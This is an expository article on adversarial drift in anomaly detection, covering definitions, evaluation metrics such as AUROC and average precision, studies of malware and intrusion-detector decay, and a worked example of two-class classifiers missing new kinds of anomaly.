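# Adversarial drift in anomaly detection: recognising kinds of anomaly that were not in the training data

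## What anomaly detection is and what adversarial drift means

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit an established pattern. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, factories to find damaged products, and security teams to find intruders on a computer network. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Data that a detector should let pass form the normal class, and data it should flag form the anomalous class.

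Developers usually have many normal examples but few anomalous ones, and the anomalies they collect may look quite different from those that appear later. For example, a network monitor built using last year's attacks must also detect new kinds of attack this year. Adversarial drift means that the anomalous class changes between training and use, while the normal class stays the same or nearly so.

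### From network traffic to an alarm

Computers on a network exchange data in small packets, and a busy network carries too many to inspect one by one. According to Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, a common solution is to group packets with the same source and destination into a "flow" and compute a set of features for each flow, such as its duration, the number of packets and the number of bytes in each direction. These features form a list of numbers, x, which is the detector's only input.

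The detector turns x into a single number, the score. Many detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers train it on normal flows until it rebuilds them well. It should rebuild other kinds of flow badly because it wasn't trained on them, so the size of the error serves as the score. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold T, which the engineers set in advance.

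Some detectors instead give higher scores to more normal items. DeepLog, a detector for system logs, predicts the next log entry and raises an alarm if the actual entry had a low predicted probability. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, likewise describes the score as the model's confidence that an item is normal. Flipping the sign of the score converts one convention into the other.

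Ruff and colleagues give the statistical idea underneath. Write p(x | normal) for the probability density of the normal class, which measures how thickly normal flows cluster around the point x. The anomalies are then the points where this density is low:

A = { x : p(x | normal) ≤ τ }

Here τ is a small cut-off. Nobody knows the true density for real network traffic, so the score stands in for it. The approach assumes that most normal data fit into a small, bounded region, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. For example, a standard bell curve stretches to infinity in both directions, but about 95% of it lies between −1.96 and 1.96. No such assumption holds for anomalies, which can lie anywhere outside that region, in several clusters or in none.

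An intruder who imitates an employee's habits closely enough produces flows in the dense region. Under the formula, these flows are not anomalies, even though the security team wants to know about them. Under another common definition, which Ruff and colleagues also mention, an anomaly is anything that comes from a different process than the normal data. Adversarial drift presupposes this definition, because it treats the anomalous class as a separate distribution that can move, even into regions where normal data lie.

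### Three ways to train a detector

A developer with only normal data can fit a one-class classifier, such as the autoencoder above. A developer who also has known anomalies can fit a two-class classifier, which is trained to find the boundary that best separates the normal examples from the anomalies.

*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised anomaly detection as training on the normal class plus examples from only some of the anomaly classes that the detector will face in use. Anomaly classes with examples in the training data are called seen, and the rest are called unseen. A data set of normal flows and password-guessing attacks could be used for supervised anomaly detection or to train a two-class classifier, depending on which attacks the developer expects. A developer who assumes that future attacks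 will also be password-guessing can use a two-class classifier. In supervised anomaly detection, the developer expects other attacks as well, and so wants a boundary that also excludes regions with no training examples from the normal class.

Researchers disagree about how useful labelled anomalies are. Ruff and colleagues are sceptical because labelled anomalies often do not exist, and where they do, they are usually too few to represent every way of being anomalous, which typically makes a supervised approach ineffective. In research on graphs (accounts and the payments between them, for instance), however, supervised methods dominate because they often reach higher accuracy, according to *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025). Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, used both approaches,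 combining one-class and two-class classifiers in a single system for spam and malware. Labels help with anomalies that resemble the labelled ones, so much of the disagreement is about how often future anomalies will resemble them.

### The definition and its history

Adversarial drift has a short formal definition. Compare the two classes at training time and in use:

p_train(x | normal) = p_use(x | normal)

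p_train(x | anomalous) ≠ p_use(x | anomalous)

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2024), in *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift*, state this condition and call it "positive distribution shift". *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) had already covered a fixed normal class and a changing anomalous one. The meaning of "positive" varies between papers in this literature. Kumagai and colleagues use it for the anomalies, as do Han and colleagues, who call training without anomalies "zero-positive" learning. Lau and colleagues use it for the normal class, which in their work is pictures of drones, and their detector should flag everything else.

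The inequality covers new kinds of anomaly, old kinds that change their appearance, and old kinds that occur in new proportions. One of Kumagai and colleagues' tests combined new kinds with new proportions. They used pictures of handwritten digits and treated even digits as normal and odd digits as anomalous. In training, the only anomalies were 7s and 9s. In use, 1s, 3s and 5s also appeared, so 7s and 9s made up a smaller share of the anomalies.

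How common anomalies are is a separate matter. If a fraction π of all flows are attacks, the traffic as a whole has the density

p(x) = π · p(x | anomalous) + (1 − π) · p(x | normal)

If a criminal group sends ten times as many copies of a familiar attack, π rises, but there is no adversarial drift as long as the mix of attacks stays the same.

The term "adversarial drift" comes from computer security. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, credit it to a malware study by Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), *Approaches to adversarial drift*. Baqazi, in slides about that study with the same title, describes the drift as changes that attackers design to evade a classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. Baqazi also defines a more neutral notion, population drift, as change over time in the probability of encountering a given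 program. Biggio and colleagues then tied adversarial drift to the class distributions. In their account, the distribution of malicious data may change between training and use because attackers manipulate the data, while the distribution of legitimate data does not change.

Lau and colleagues cite Biggio's work for the term adversarial drift, but they use it for any shift in the distribution of anomalies, whether or not an attacker causes it. In their example, a drone detector trained with birds and planes as anomalies then encounters jeeps and cranes, which are not trying to evade it. Kumagai and colleagues likewise group attackers who change their methods with new pathogens in medical diagnosis and the great variety of defects in factory inspection.

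In the broad usage, then, adversarial drift is any change confined to the anomalous class, whether or not an adversary causes it. Sethi and Kantardzic use a narrower definition, in which only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the particular classifier in use (because attackers probe it first), and the change always aims to defeat that classifier. The broad usage lets the same mathematics apply to malware, diseases and faulty products, but it hides a difference in difficulty. A new pathogen may happen to fall into a detector's blind spot, whereas an attacker looks for one, so good results on jeeps are weak evidence that a detector will catch attackers.

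### Other changes that resemble it

Concept drift is the broadest of the related terms. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) uses the term for any change in a data distribution over time, with causes that include the seasons, changed demand and ageing sensors. An online shop whose traffic triples every December has concept drift. Adversarial drift is a special case of concept drift, so a network that faces new attacks has it too.

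Normality shift is a change in the normal class. Han and colleagues point to new software patches, devices and protocols as causes. A company that installs video phones will produce innocent flows unlike anything in the training data, and these set off alarms. In image data, the cause may be new lighting, a new pose or a new background, which Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) examine in *Anomaly Detection Under Distribution Shift*. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* reports that normality shift substantially lowered a graph anomaly detector's performance on every data set tested.

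One-class detectors are trained without anomalies, so they contain no model of past attacks that could go out of date. Han and colleagues call them "immune" to drift in the anomalous class for this reason, but that is true only in a narrow sense. New attacks can lie closer to normal traffic than the old ones did, and a one-class detector will then miss more of them, even if its model of normal traffic is up to date.

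*Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. Suppose a firm trains a monitor at its head office, where most flows are web browsing, and moves it to a branch where most are file transfers. This is covariate shift if a flow of a given description is as likely to be an attack at the branch as at the head office.

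Adversarial drift generally breaks that condition, as a small calculation shows. Take 100,000 flows, of which 1,000 are attacks. Large night-time uploads make up 0.1% of the normal flows and 10% of the attacks, which gives 99 innocent uploads and 100 malicious ones. Such an upload is an attack about half the time. Now the attackers turn to stealing data, and half of all attacks take this form. The 99 innocent uploads are still there, but 500 malicious ones accompany them, and an upload that looks the same as before is an attack 83% of the time. One change can still count as both adversarial drift and covariate shift if it affects only inputs that normal data never produce, because any such input is certain to be an anomaly before the change and after it. (*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses "covariate shift" in another way again, for anomalies that differ from normal items in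 low-level appearance and not in kind. A cut in the texture of a carpet would be an example.)

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a single input, computed to alter a model's output while leaving the input's meaning intact. Faint noise over a photograph of a bird, for example, might lead a drone detector to accept the bird as a drone. Lau and colleagues attacked their own detectors this way. Perturbing one photograph does not change what birds in general look like. But when attackers perturb everything they send, the distribution of anomalies in use differs from the one in the training data, and the perturbations add up to adversarial drift.

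### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In machine learning, "zero-shot" describes success on a category without any labelled examples of it. In anomaly detection, that category can be one of two different things. Lau and colleagues use "zero-shot generalisation" to mean that a detector with a known normal class correctly flags an unseen anomaly class. The network monitor, for example, has abundant data on the company's ordinary traffic, and only the attacks are new.

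In industrial inspection, by contrast, "zero-shot anomaly detection" often means that the normal class itself is new. A system trained on images of bottles and cables must find faulty screws without a single training image of a good screw. The difficulty is establishing what normal looks like, usually with the help of a large model pretrained on general images and text. A system may do this well and still be poor at catching new attacks on a familiar network, or the reverse, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. Handling adversarial drift requires the ability that Lau and colleagues describe.

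### How to measure a detector

The detection rate is the share of anomalies that a detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of normal items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so each means little without the other. Accuracy is misleading when anomalies are rare. Kumagai and colleagues give the example of one anomaly for every 99 normal items, where a classifier that labels every item normal is 99% accurate.

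To compare detectors without settling on a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item:

AUROC = P( s(x_anomalous) > s(x_normal) )

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and four normal flows score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of an attack and a normal flow, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

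Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against the detection rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. In the small example, the highest-scoring item is an attack, so precision at that point is 1. The second attack ranks third, so two of the top three items are attacks and precision is 2/3. Average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83. If we replace each normal flow with ten that have the same score, the AUROC is still 0.875. But ten normal flows now rank above the second attack, so precision at that point falls to 2/12 and average precision falls to 0.58.

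Average precision therefore depends on how common the class is, and its chance level equals the class's share of the test set. Lau and colleagues compute it for retrieving drones. With 100 drones and 290 birds, chance is 100/390, or 0.256. When they compare drones with all their anomaly classes together, chance is 0.035. An average precision of 0.3 would be barely better than chance in the comparison with birds, but far above chance in the pooled one.

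Rarity matters even more once a detector is in use, because even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. According to Baqazi, the malware experiments of Kantchelian and colleagues kept the false alarm rate below 1%. On a network with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal events. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and an analyst who spent two minutes on each would need more than 330 hours to check one day's alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and nearly half of all its alarms would be real.

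This improvement barely changes the AUROC. If we draw the simplest curve for each detector, with straight lines from the corners of the plot to its one known operating point, the area under the curve rises only from 0.945 to 0.950, even though false alarms fall a hundredfold. For rare anomalies, the detection rate at a very low false alarm rate is therefore more informative.

The same arithmetic shows how adversarial drift affects a detector. At a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate depends only on the normal class, which has not changed, so it stays at 1%. The detection rate depends on the anomalous class. If it falls from 90% to 30% because attackers have changed their methods, the detector misses 70 attacks a day instead of 10, while the daily number of alarms falls from 10,089 to 10,029. That drop of 60 is smaller than the day-to-day variation expected by chance, which is about 100.

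## How anomalies change after training, and why detectors meet them unlabelled

A detection rate can fall from 90% to 30% for different reasons. A new kind of anomaly may arise without anyone planning it, a known kind may change its appearance, or attackers may learn what the detector misses and send only that. The cause largely determines whether the drift will stop once developers repair the detector.

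### New kinds that nobody designed

Suppose a glass bottle factory trains an inspection camera on good bottles and two known defects, cracks and chips. A supplier later changes the lubricant for the moulds, and some bottles come out with a faint cloudy patch near the base. The good bottles look the same as before, but the anomalous class now includes a kind of defect that was not in the training data. Medicine has the same problem when a new pathogen starts to circulate after a hospital has trained its system on scans of known infections.

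The anomalous class can also grow because the detector moves. If someone points the camera of Lau and colleagues' drone detector at a building site, it may record cranes, which are common objects but new to this detector. When the anomalous class is everything except drones, any set of labelled anomalies covers only a tiny part of it, and much of the drift comes from that limited coverage.

This kind of drift happens independently of the detector. The cloudy patch doesn't get fainter once inspectors have learned to spot it, so an updated detector keeps working until another production accident creates a new kind of defect.

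### Known kinds that change

Malware analysts group malicious programs that share some of their code into families. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) describes three ways a family changes. Its programmers add functions and fix bugs, as they would in any software. Their tools also change, and a new version of a compiler produces different bytes from the same source code. Malware authors also often run the finished program through a packer, which encrypts or compresses the code and attaches a short routine to restore it at start-up. By using a new encryption key for each copy, a packer can produce thousands of files that look very different but do the same thing.

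Singh and colleagues wanted to know how much this adds up to. An antivirus company gave them more than 3,500 samples of three families of trojans and backdoors (Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient), spanning over five years, with the packing already removed. They described each sample in two ways. One description counted pairs of neighbouring bytes. The other used pairs of neighbouring instructions, such as a "push" followed by a "call", and gave more weight to the rarer pairs. They then picked an early sample from each family and compared every later one with it, using the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers:

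cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

The result is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no feature in common. In a drifting family, it should fall over the years.

For instruction pairs, the similarities in all three families stayed in flat bands rather than falling, as if a few versions of each program had coexisted throughout. For byte pairs, the similarities for Hupigon and Pcclient were also flat, but Agent's jumped from about 0.73 to about 0.98 in the last days of December 2008. The same Agent programs drifted suddenly with one set of features and hardly at all with the other. How much an anomalous class drifts therefore depends on the features as well as the anomalies, because a change in the malware that leaves the feature list x unchanged does not affect the detector.

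Singh and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained four kinds of classifier on older samples and again on newer ones, then gave both versions the same test set. For three of the four, accuracy at telling malware from harmless files differed by less than half a percentage point between the two versions. The fourth, which compares each file with its nearest neighbours, did badly when trained on the older samples (71%) and worse when trained on the newer ones (45%).

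The evidence is limited, though. Of the 1,902 Agent samples, 1,548 carry one of three timestamps, so they probably came from three programs that someone packed repeatedly, and the data for that family represent a few days far better than they represent years. The harmless files were all Windows XP system files, which makes classification easier than it would be in an office. A detector at the network's edge also usually receives malware that is still packed, which hides the stable instruction patterns. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising their result to all malware.

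Results from a much larger data set are less reassuring. Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, used about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2021, described by features such as the system functions they call and the web addresses they contain. The number of distinct features grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end. An outdated feature list is therefore one plausible reason for a detector to fail.

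Zhang compared three detectors. The first was trained only on the first three months of data, the second was retrained every month with its original list of 20,000 features, and the third was retrained every month with newly chosen features. The first detector got worse over time. The other two performed almost equally well throughout, even though only about 2,100 of the original features still occurred in any app at the end of 2021. The old features remained useful, but their distribution across malicious and harmless apps had changed. So the stability that Singh and colleagues found in instruction pairs does not extend to every sensible set of features.

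### Attacks that someone selected because they pass

An attacker can change which anomalies a detector encounters without inventing anything new. Suppose an attacker can produce 1,000 variants of a malicious program, and the detector catches 900 of them. If the attacker can test the variants against the detector beforehand, they can release only the 100 it misses. The detection rate then falls from 90% in the laboratory to zero on the released variants.

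*Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites earlier research which found that malware developers often upload early versions of their malware to public scanning services and revise the code until no scanner flags it. The best-known service, VirusTotal, checks each file with about 70 antivirus products. Defenders also rely on VirusTotal.

The defender eventually collects some of the missed files, labels them and retrains the classifier. Attackers then test their files against the new version, and the cycle starts again. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that, because the attacks react to a specific classifier, its designer has some control over where they go next. Two classifiers with the same accuracy leave different gaps, so the attacks on them move in different directions.

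Closing every gap may not be the best use of that control. If the only region still open is the one where normal data lie, well-informed attackers will imitate normal items so closely that the two classes overlap, and retraining on the same features cannot separate them. The defender must then find new features, which is slow manual work. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that it is better to make evasion slightly easier if the attacks stay recognisable afterwards. That seems right for spam, where a few missed messages do little harm, but it is much harder to accept for a hospital network, where a single intrusion can do most of the damage.

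*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial test of whether files that get past one detector also get past others. Its more than 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024 include 6,315 malicious ones that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first. Five or more unrelated products flagged them when they were rescanned at least 30 days later.

Joyce and colleagues trained their own classifier after these files first appeared, so nobody could have tuned the files against it. Its AUROC was 0.997 on ordinary recent malware and 0.954 on the files that had got past the commercial products, which means that the share of pairs in which a harmless file scores as more suspicious than a malicious one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. Whatever got the files past those products also worked to some extent against the new classifier. This doesn't prove intent to evade detection, since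 some of the files may simply have been unusual.

### How fast detectors decay

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled the longest record, *LAMDA*, which covers about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, when there was no usable data. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it. They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year to measure initial performance, and tested on all later apps.

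The classifier that performed best at the start, which combines many small decision trees, came close to the textbook picture of adversarial drift. It missed 1.7% of the malware in the held-back months, 50.5% in 2016 and 2017, and an average of 64.1% from 2018 to 2025. Over the same three periods, its false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.9% to 1.3%.

Performance declined unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and dropping again from 2023 to 2024. Haque and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an older collection of apps, where the share of missed malware rose from 22% to 48% within a year and then levelled off at about 45%. A constant yearly rate of decline would not fit either record.

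Other measurements range widely. *Moirae* (2026) reports that an older Android detector, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, was right about 92.5% of the apps from 2017 and only 61.5% of those from 2021. *AsmRAG* (2026) found a much milder decline in three malware detectors, which lost between 1.7 and 4.3 points of F1 over about 18 months. F1 is a common summary of precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

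These studies differ in their features, their data and the years they cover, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the gap.

A detector may decay very little over a few months. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on one year of files and tested it on files from the next twelve weeks, and it still caught 94.5% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 1%. Average precision was 0.997 on the whole test set but 0.90 on 75 malware families that had at least ten files in those twelve weeks and none in the training year. The researchers conclude that the classifier copes with new versions of old families but has trouble with new families.

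The direction is plausible, but the two figures are not comparable. Half the files in the whole test set are malicious, while the new families make up less than 1% of the set used to test them, and that difference alone lowers average precision. An AUROC for the new families would have allowed a comparison, but Joyce and colleagues do not report one.

In network data, the normal class also tends to change. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, studied the domain names that botnets use. A botnet is a group of infected computers under remote control. If they all contacted one fixed address, defenders would block it, so the malware computes a long list of new names, and its operators need to register only some of them. Lee and colleagues trained a detector on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on each year from 2020 to 2025.

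The detector missed 6.7% of malicious names, up from 4.0%, and 14.4% of those from families absent from the training data. Its false alarm rate rose from 3.3% to 9.7%. Legitimate names change quickly, with about a third of a list of the million most popular sites replaced within a year, and the detector misclassified a genuine Chinese site called hexieshaanxi as machine-generated. Adversarial drift and normality shift occurred together, and on these figures the normality shift did more damage.

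But some of that rise may come from how Lee and colleagues collected the data. One of their two sources of legitimate names ended in 2022, and the number of legitimate names they gathered per year fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024, when the false alarm rate doubled. The malicious data also changed in 2024, when the archive's count of families went from 81 to 148 and the share of missed names rose from 4.7% to 6.6%.

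In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a well-known set of traffic flows recorded in a laboratory in 2017 and tested it on the 2018 edition. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.61, although the types of attack were largely the same. But the laboratory had been rebuilt with 420 target computers instead of 10, so the drop can't be attributed to the passage of time alone.

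A second test by Gupta and colleagues avoids that problem. They trained on one month of traffic from a real internet provider and tested on the next, and F1 still fell from 0.96 to 0.69. A detector can therefore perform much worse within weeks, but the test doesn't show how much of the loss is adversarial drift, because F1 reflects missed attacks, false alarms and changes in how common attacks are.

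### The first cases have no label

When a new attack reaches a company's network, the detector has to score it immediately, without having trained on any examples of it. If the detector misses the attack, nothing marks the error, and the attack's flows stay in the logs among millions of normal ones. Somebody has to discover the attack, perhaps through the damage it does or a warning from another company, before an analyst can confirm what it is and label the flows. The developers then gather enough cases to learn from, retrain the detector, and check that the false alarm rate hasn't risen. The attack belongs to a seen class only once they have installed the new version.

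Several of the studies above measured or assumed a piece of this delay, though none of them timed the whole sequence:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Antivirus products recognise a file that all of them first missed | At some point before a rescan 30 or more days later (Joyce and colleagues) |
| Researchers collect the verdicts that serve as final labels | 90 days or more after a file first appears (Joyce and colleagues) |
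| New labels for malicious domain names arrive | Once a year (Lee and colleagues) |
| Developers retrain | Every month in an experiment that assumed plentiful labels (Zhang) |

The 30 days are the gap between two scans, and the products may have caught up with a given file at any point between them. The 90 days are also a choice, made by careful researchers, and a company in a hurry would accept rougher labels sooner.

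Even moderate delays can lead to thousands of missed attacks. In the earlier example, the network receives 100 attacks a day, and after the drift the detector misses 70 of them instead of 10. Suppose labels take 30 days to arrive and the developers retrain monthly, so that a new label waits another 15 days on average. In those 45 days the detector misses 3,150 attacks, 2,700 more than it would have missed without the drift.

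The usual way to keep a detector up to date is to have experts regularly label a selection of new samples, which *Trident* describes as effective but slow and costly. The selection can also miss rare attacks. Gupta and colleagues tried a standard method that sends an analyst the flows the classifier is least certain about, and it failed to pick out rare attacks such as password guessing against file servers. Classifiers often misclassify rare attacks with high confidence, so these flows never reach the analyst.

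Labels also arrive late in other fields. A bottle factory may learn about the cloudy patches only when a customer returns a pallet, and the owners of a drone detector have to wait for someone to look through the footage.

Developers can't collect examples of all future anomalies in advance because they can't list the kinds that will appear. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 malware families in their data, and almost half of them had five files or fewer. During the twelve test weeks, 75 sizeable families appeared for the first time, about six a week. Of the 148 families of domain names that Lee and colleagues studied, 83 appeared only after the training period. Haque and colleagues had 150,000 malicious apps that their labelling tool could not assign to any family.

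Detectors therefore need zero-shot generalisation, the only protection they can offer between the first attack and retraining. Its value depends on how much harm the early cases do. A few cloudy bottles are a nuisance, but the first successful ransomware attack may be the only one that matters to the victim.

AI is also making new attacks easier to produce. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of a set of hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result measures drift directly, because AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and more attacks of familiar kinds would raise only π, the share of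 attacks in the traffic.

### The case against asking for novelty

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued that detecting unseen attacks requires machine learning to do what it does worst. They began by noting that researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, yet organisations running real networks hardly used them and relied instead on matching traffic against descriptions of known attacks.

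They explain that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training examples. An online shop recommends books by finding customers with similar tastes, and a spam filter learns from plenty of both spam and ordinary mail. A detector of novel attacks has examples only of normal traffic, and it must treat whatever differs from them as hostile. This is reasonable only if the training data contain every kind of normal traffic, which they never do on a large network. Normal traffic is so varied that strange flows turn up all the time, and most of them are harmless.

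Mistakes also do more harm in security than in a bookshop, since a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may lose the company its data. An analyst can learn from a high score that a flow is unusual, but not what is wrong with it. A detector that raised 9,999 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, could be useless however well it spotted novelty, because nobody would read its alarms. On this view, a security team would stop more attacks by describing known ones quickly and catching their variants than by looking for new kinds.

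Some newer measurements support Sommer and Paxson, and suggest that much new malware resembles the old. Joyce and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on labelled malware, and it caught nearly all the malware of the following twelve weeks. With monthly retraining, Zhang's detectors kept up for years.

Both results depend on a steady supply of labels, however, and neither helps the first victims of a new family. In *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022) defend anomaly detection because a tool that matches known patterns, such as web requests that mention a server's password file, can find only what somebody has already written down. They concede that after some 40 years of work, intrusion detection systems still regularly raise false alarms and sometimes miss intrusions.

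Rimmer and colleagues also make an observation that weakens the objection somewhat. An advanced intruder may break in by a method nobody has seen before, but the stolen data still have to leave the network, and that transfer may be obvious in the outgoing traffic. A detector doesn't have to recognise the new method of entry if it can flag one unusual consequence of the intrusion.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how varied the normal class is. Bottles from one mould are supposed to be identical, so an odd-looking bottle is quite likely to be a bad one. The objection is therefore weak for bottles, but it is strong for an open company network. Sommer and Paxson, who were writing about networks, advised researchers to narrow the task rather than abandon it. For a company, that might mean watching a single web application whose normal requests all look much alike.

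## Why training on known anomalies can miss new ones

A two-class classifier trained on normal data and labelled anomalies can detect almost all anomalies like those in its training data. It can still miss other kinds, including some that look nothing like normal data.

### Errors that cost nothing in training

Training a two-class classifier f means adjusting it until it makes as few errors as possible on the labelled examples. Write y₁ for the correct label of the first example, x₁, and so on up to the nth. Let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training then tries to minimise the average loss:

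(1/n) · [ ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ]

Every term in this sum belongs to a training example, so if a region of feature space contains no examples, the sum is the same whether the classifier labels that region normal or anomalous. The label then depends on the type of classifier. A classifier with a straight-line boundary, for example, labels everything on one side of the line normal, however far it lies from any normal example.

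More data of the same kinds would not solve the problem. With unlimited data, the best two-class classifier compares two densities and labels x normal wherever

p(x | normal) / p(x | known anomalous) ≥ ρ

Here ρ is a cut-off that depends on how common anomalies are and how much each type of error matters. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, point out that this ratio can be huge where both densities are tiny. In their example, a medical detector is trained on healthy people and on sick patients who all have high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among the healthy people but even rarer among those sick patients, so the classifier labels patients with very low blood pressure as healthy.

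The same thing has happened with detectors of computer-generated images, for which real photographs are the normal class. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), researchers trained a detector on fakes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. It labelled fakes from diffusion models, a newer type, as real. The detector had learned to recognise the traces that GANs leave, and it put every image without them in the "real" class, which the researchers call a "sink class". *Stay-Positive* (2025) still described training on fakes from one chosen family of generators as the well-established method.

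### How much error the drift adds

Biggio and colleagues worked out what drift costs a classifier. They represent the attacker as a function a, which turns each malicious item x into a modified item a(x) and leaves normal items alone. The risk R(f) is the classifier's expected loss. Between training and use, it changes by

R_use(f) − R_train(f) = E[ ℓ(y, f(a(x))) − ℓ(y, f(x)) ]

where E is the average over all items, normal and malicious. For a normal item, a(x) is just x, so the two losses cancel. For a malicious item, each loss is 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if not. The added risk is therefore exactly the rise in missed anomalies, weighted by the share π of items that are anomalous:

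R_use(f) − R_train(f) = π · (miss rate in use − miss rate in training)

In the earlier network example, the added risk is 0.00006, or the 60 extra missed attacks per million events. The formula applies to any change confined to the anomalous class, whether or not an attacker causes it.

Biggio and colleagues also compare f with f*, the best classifier for the data in use. The difference R_use(f) − R_use(f*) measures how much worse f does because it was trained on the old anomalies. A developer can't train f* without knowing how the anomalies will change, but can label as anomalous every region where normal data hardly ever occur. This is the idea behind Biggio and colleagues' combination of one-class and two-class classifiers. It causes few extra false alarms, because few normal items fall in those regions, and it shrinks the part of the feature space where attackers can avoid detection.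 The researchers add that this part may be much larger when there are many features.

### A worked example

The effect is easy to calculate with a single feature. Suppose that normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and that known anomalies follow N(4, 1). If the training set contains equal numbers of both, the best boundary lies where the two densities are equal. The logarithm of their ratio is

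log [ p(x | known anomalous) / p(x | normal) ] = x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 8

which is zero at x = 2. The two-class classifier therefore flags everything above 2. It catches 97.7% of the known anomalies, with a false alarm rate of 2.3%.

Now a new kind of anomaly appears that follows N(−4, 1). It is as far from the normal data as the old kind, but on the other side. The classifier flags only those new anomalies that lie more than six standard deviations above their mean, which is about one in a billion.

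The classifier is also extremely confident in these errors. At x = −4 the logarithm is −24, so the item is about 26 billion times more likely under the distribution of normal items than under the distribution of known anomalies. For the most typical normal item, at x = 0, the same ratio is only about 3,000. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the classifier nearly always ranks the new anomalies as less anomalous than the normal items (the AUROC is 0.002). Sending the least certain cases to an analyst wouldn't help either, because the new anomalies would rarely be among them.

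If the developer instead flags everything far from zero, using the rule |x| > 2, the detector catches 97.7% of both kinds of anomaly. False alarms double from 2.3% to 4.6%, because the rule also flags the lower tail of the normal data. If that is too many, the developer can widen the limits to |x| > 2.28, which brings false alarms back to 2.3% and still catches 95.7% of both kinds. The detector then catches the new kind but misses two percentage points more of the old kind.

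Both rules catch only about 16% of new anomalies that follow N(1, 1), because most of these anomalies lie where normal data are common. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch half of them but would also flag 16% of normal items. The developer needs another feature that separates these anomalies from normal items.

Extra features may go unused, though. Suppose a detector has 100 independent features and the known anomalies differ from normal data only in the first. The best two-class rule then ignores the other 99. A new anomaly that is very unusual in one of those 99 but ordinary in the first sets off an alarm 2.3% of the time, as often as a normal item does.

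Bagirov, Ivanov and Shpilman show a similar failure on artificial data with two features in *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* (2022). A model trained on normal items and an unlabelled mixture containing the old anomalies missed all of the anomalies when they moved, while a one-class model was unaffected.

### What labelled anomalies do to a detector's score

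A developer can add labelled anomalies to the training of a one-class detector instead of training a plain two-class classifier. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested how this affects the detection of anomaly classes without labels. They compared two one-class detectors with four supervised versions. One of the one-class detectors, Deep SVDD, uses a neural network to map normal items close to a central point and scores each item by its distance from that point. Its supervised version, Deep SAD, also pushes labelled anomalies away from the point.

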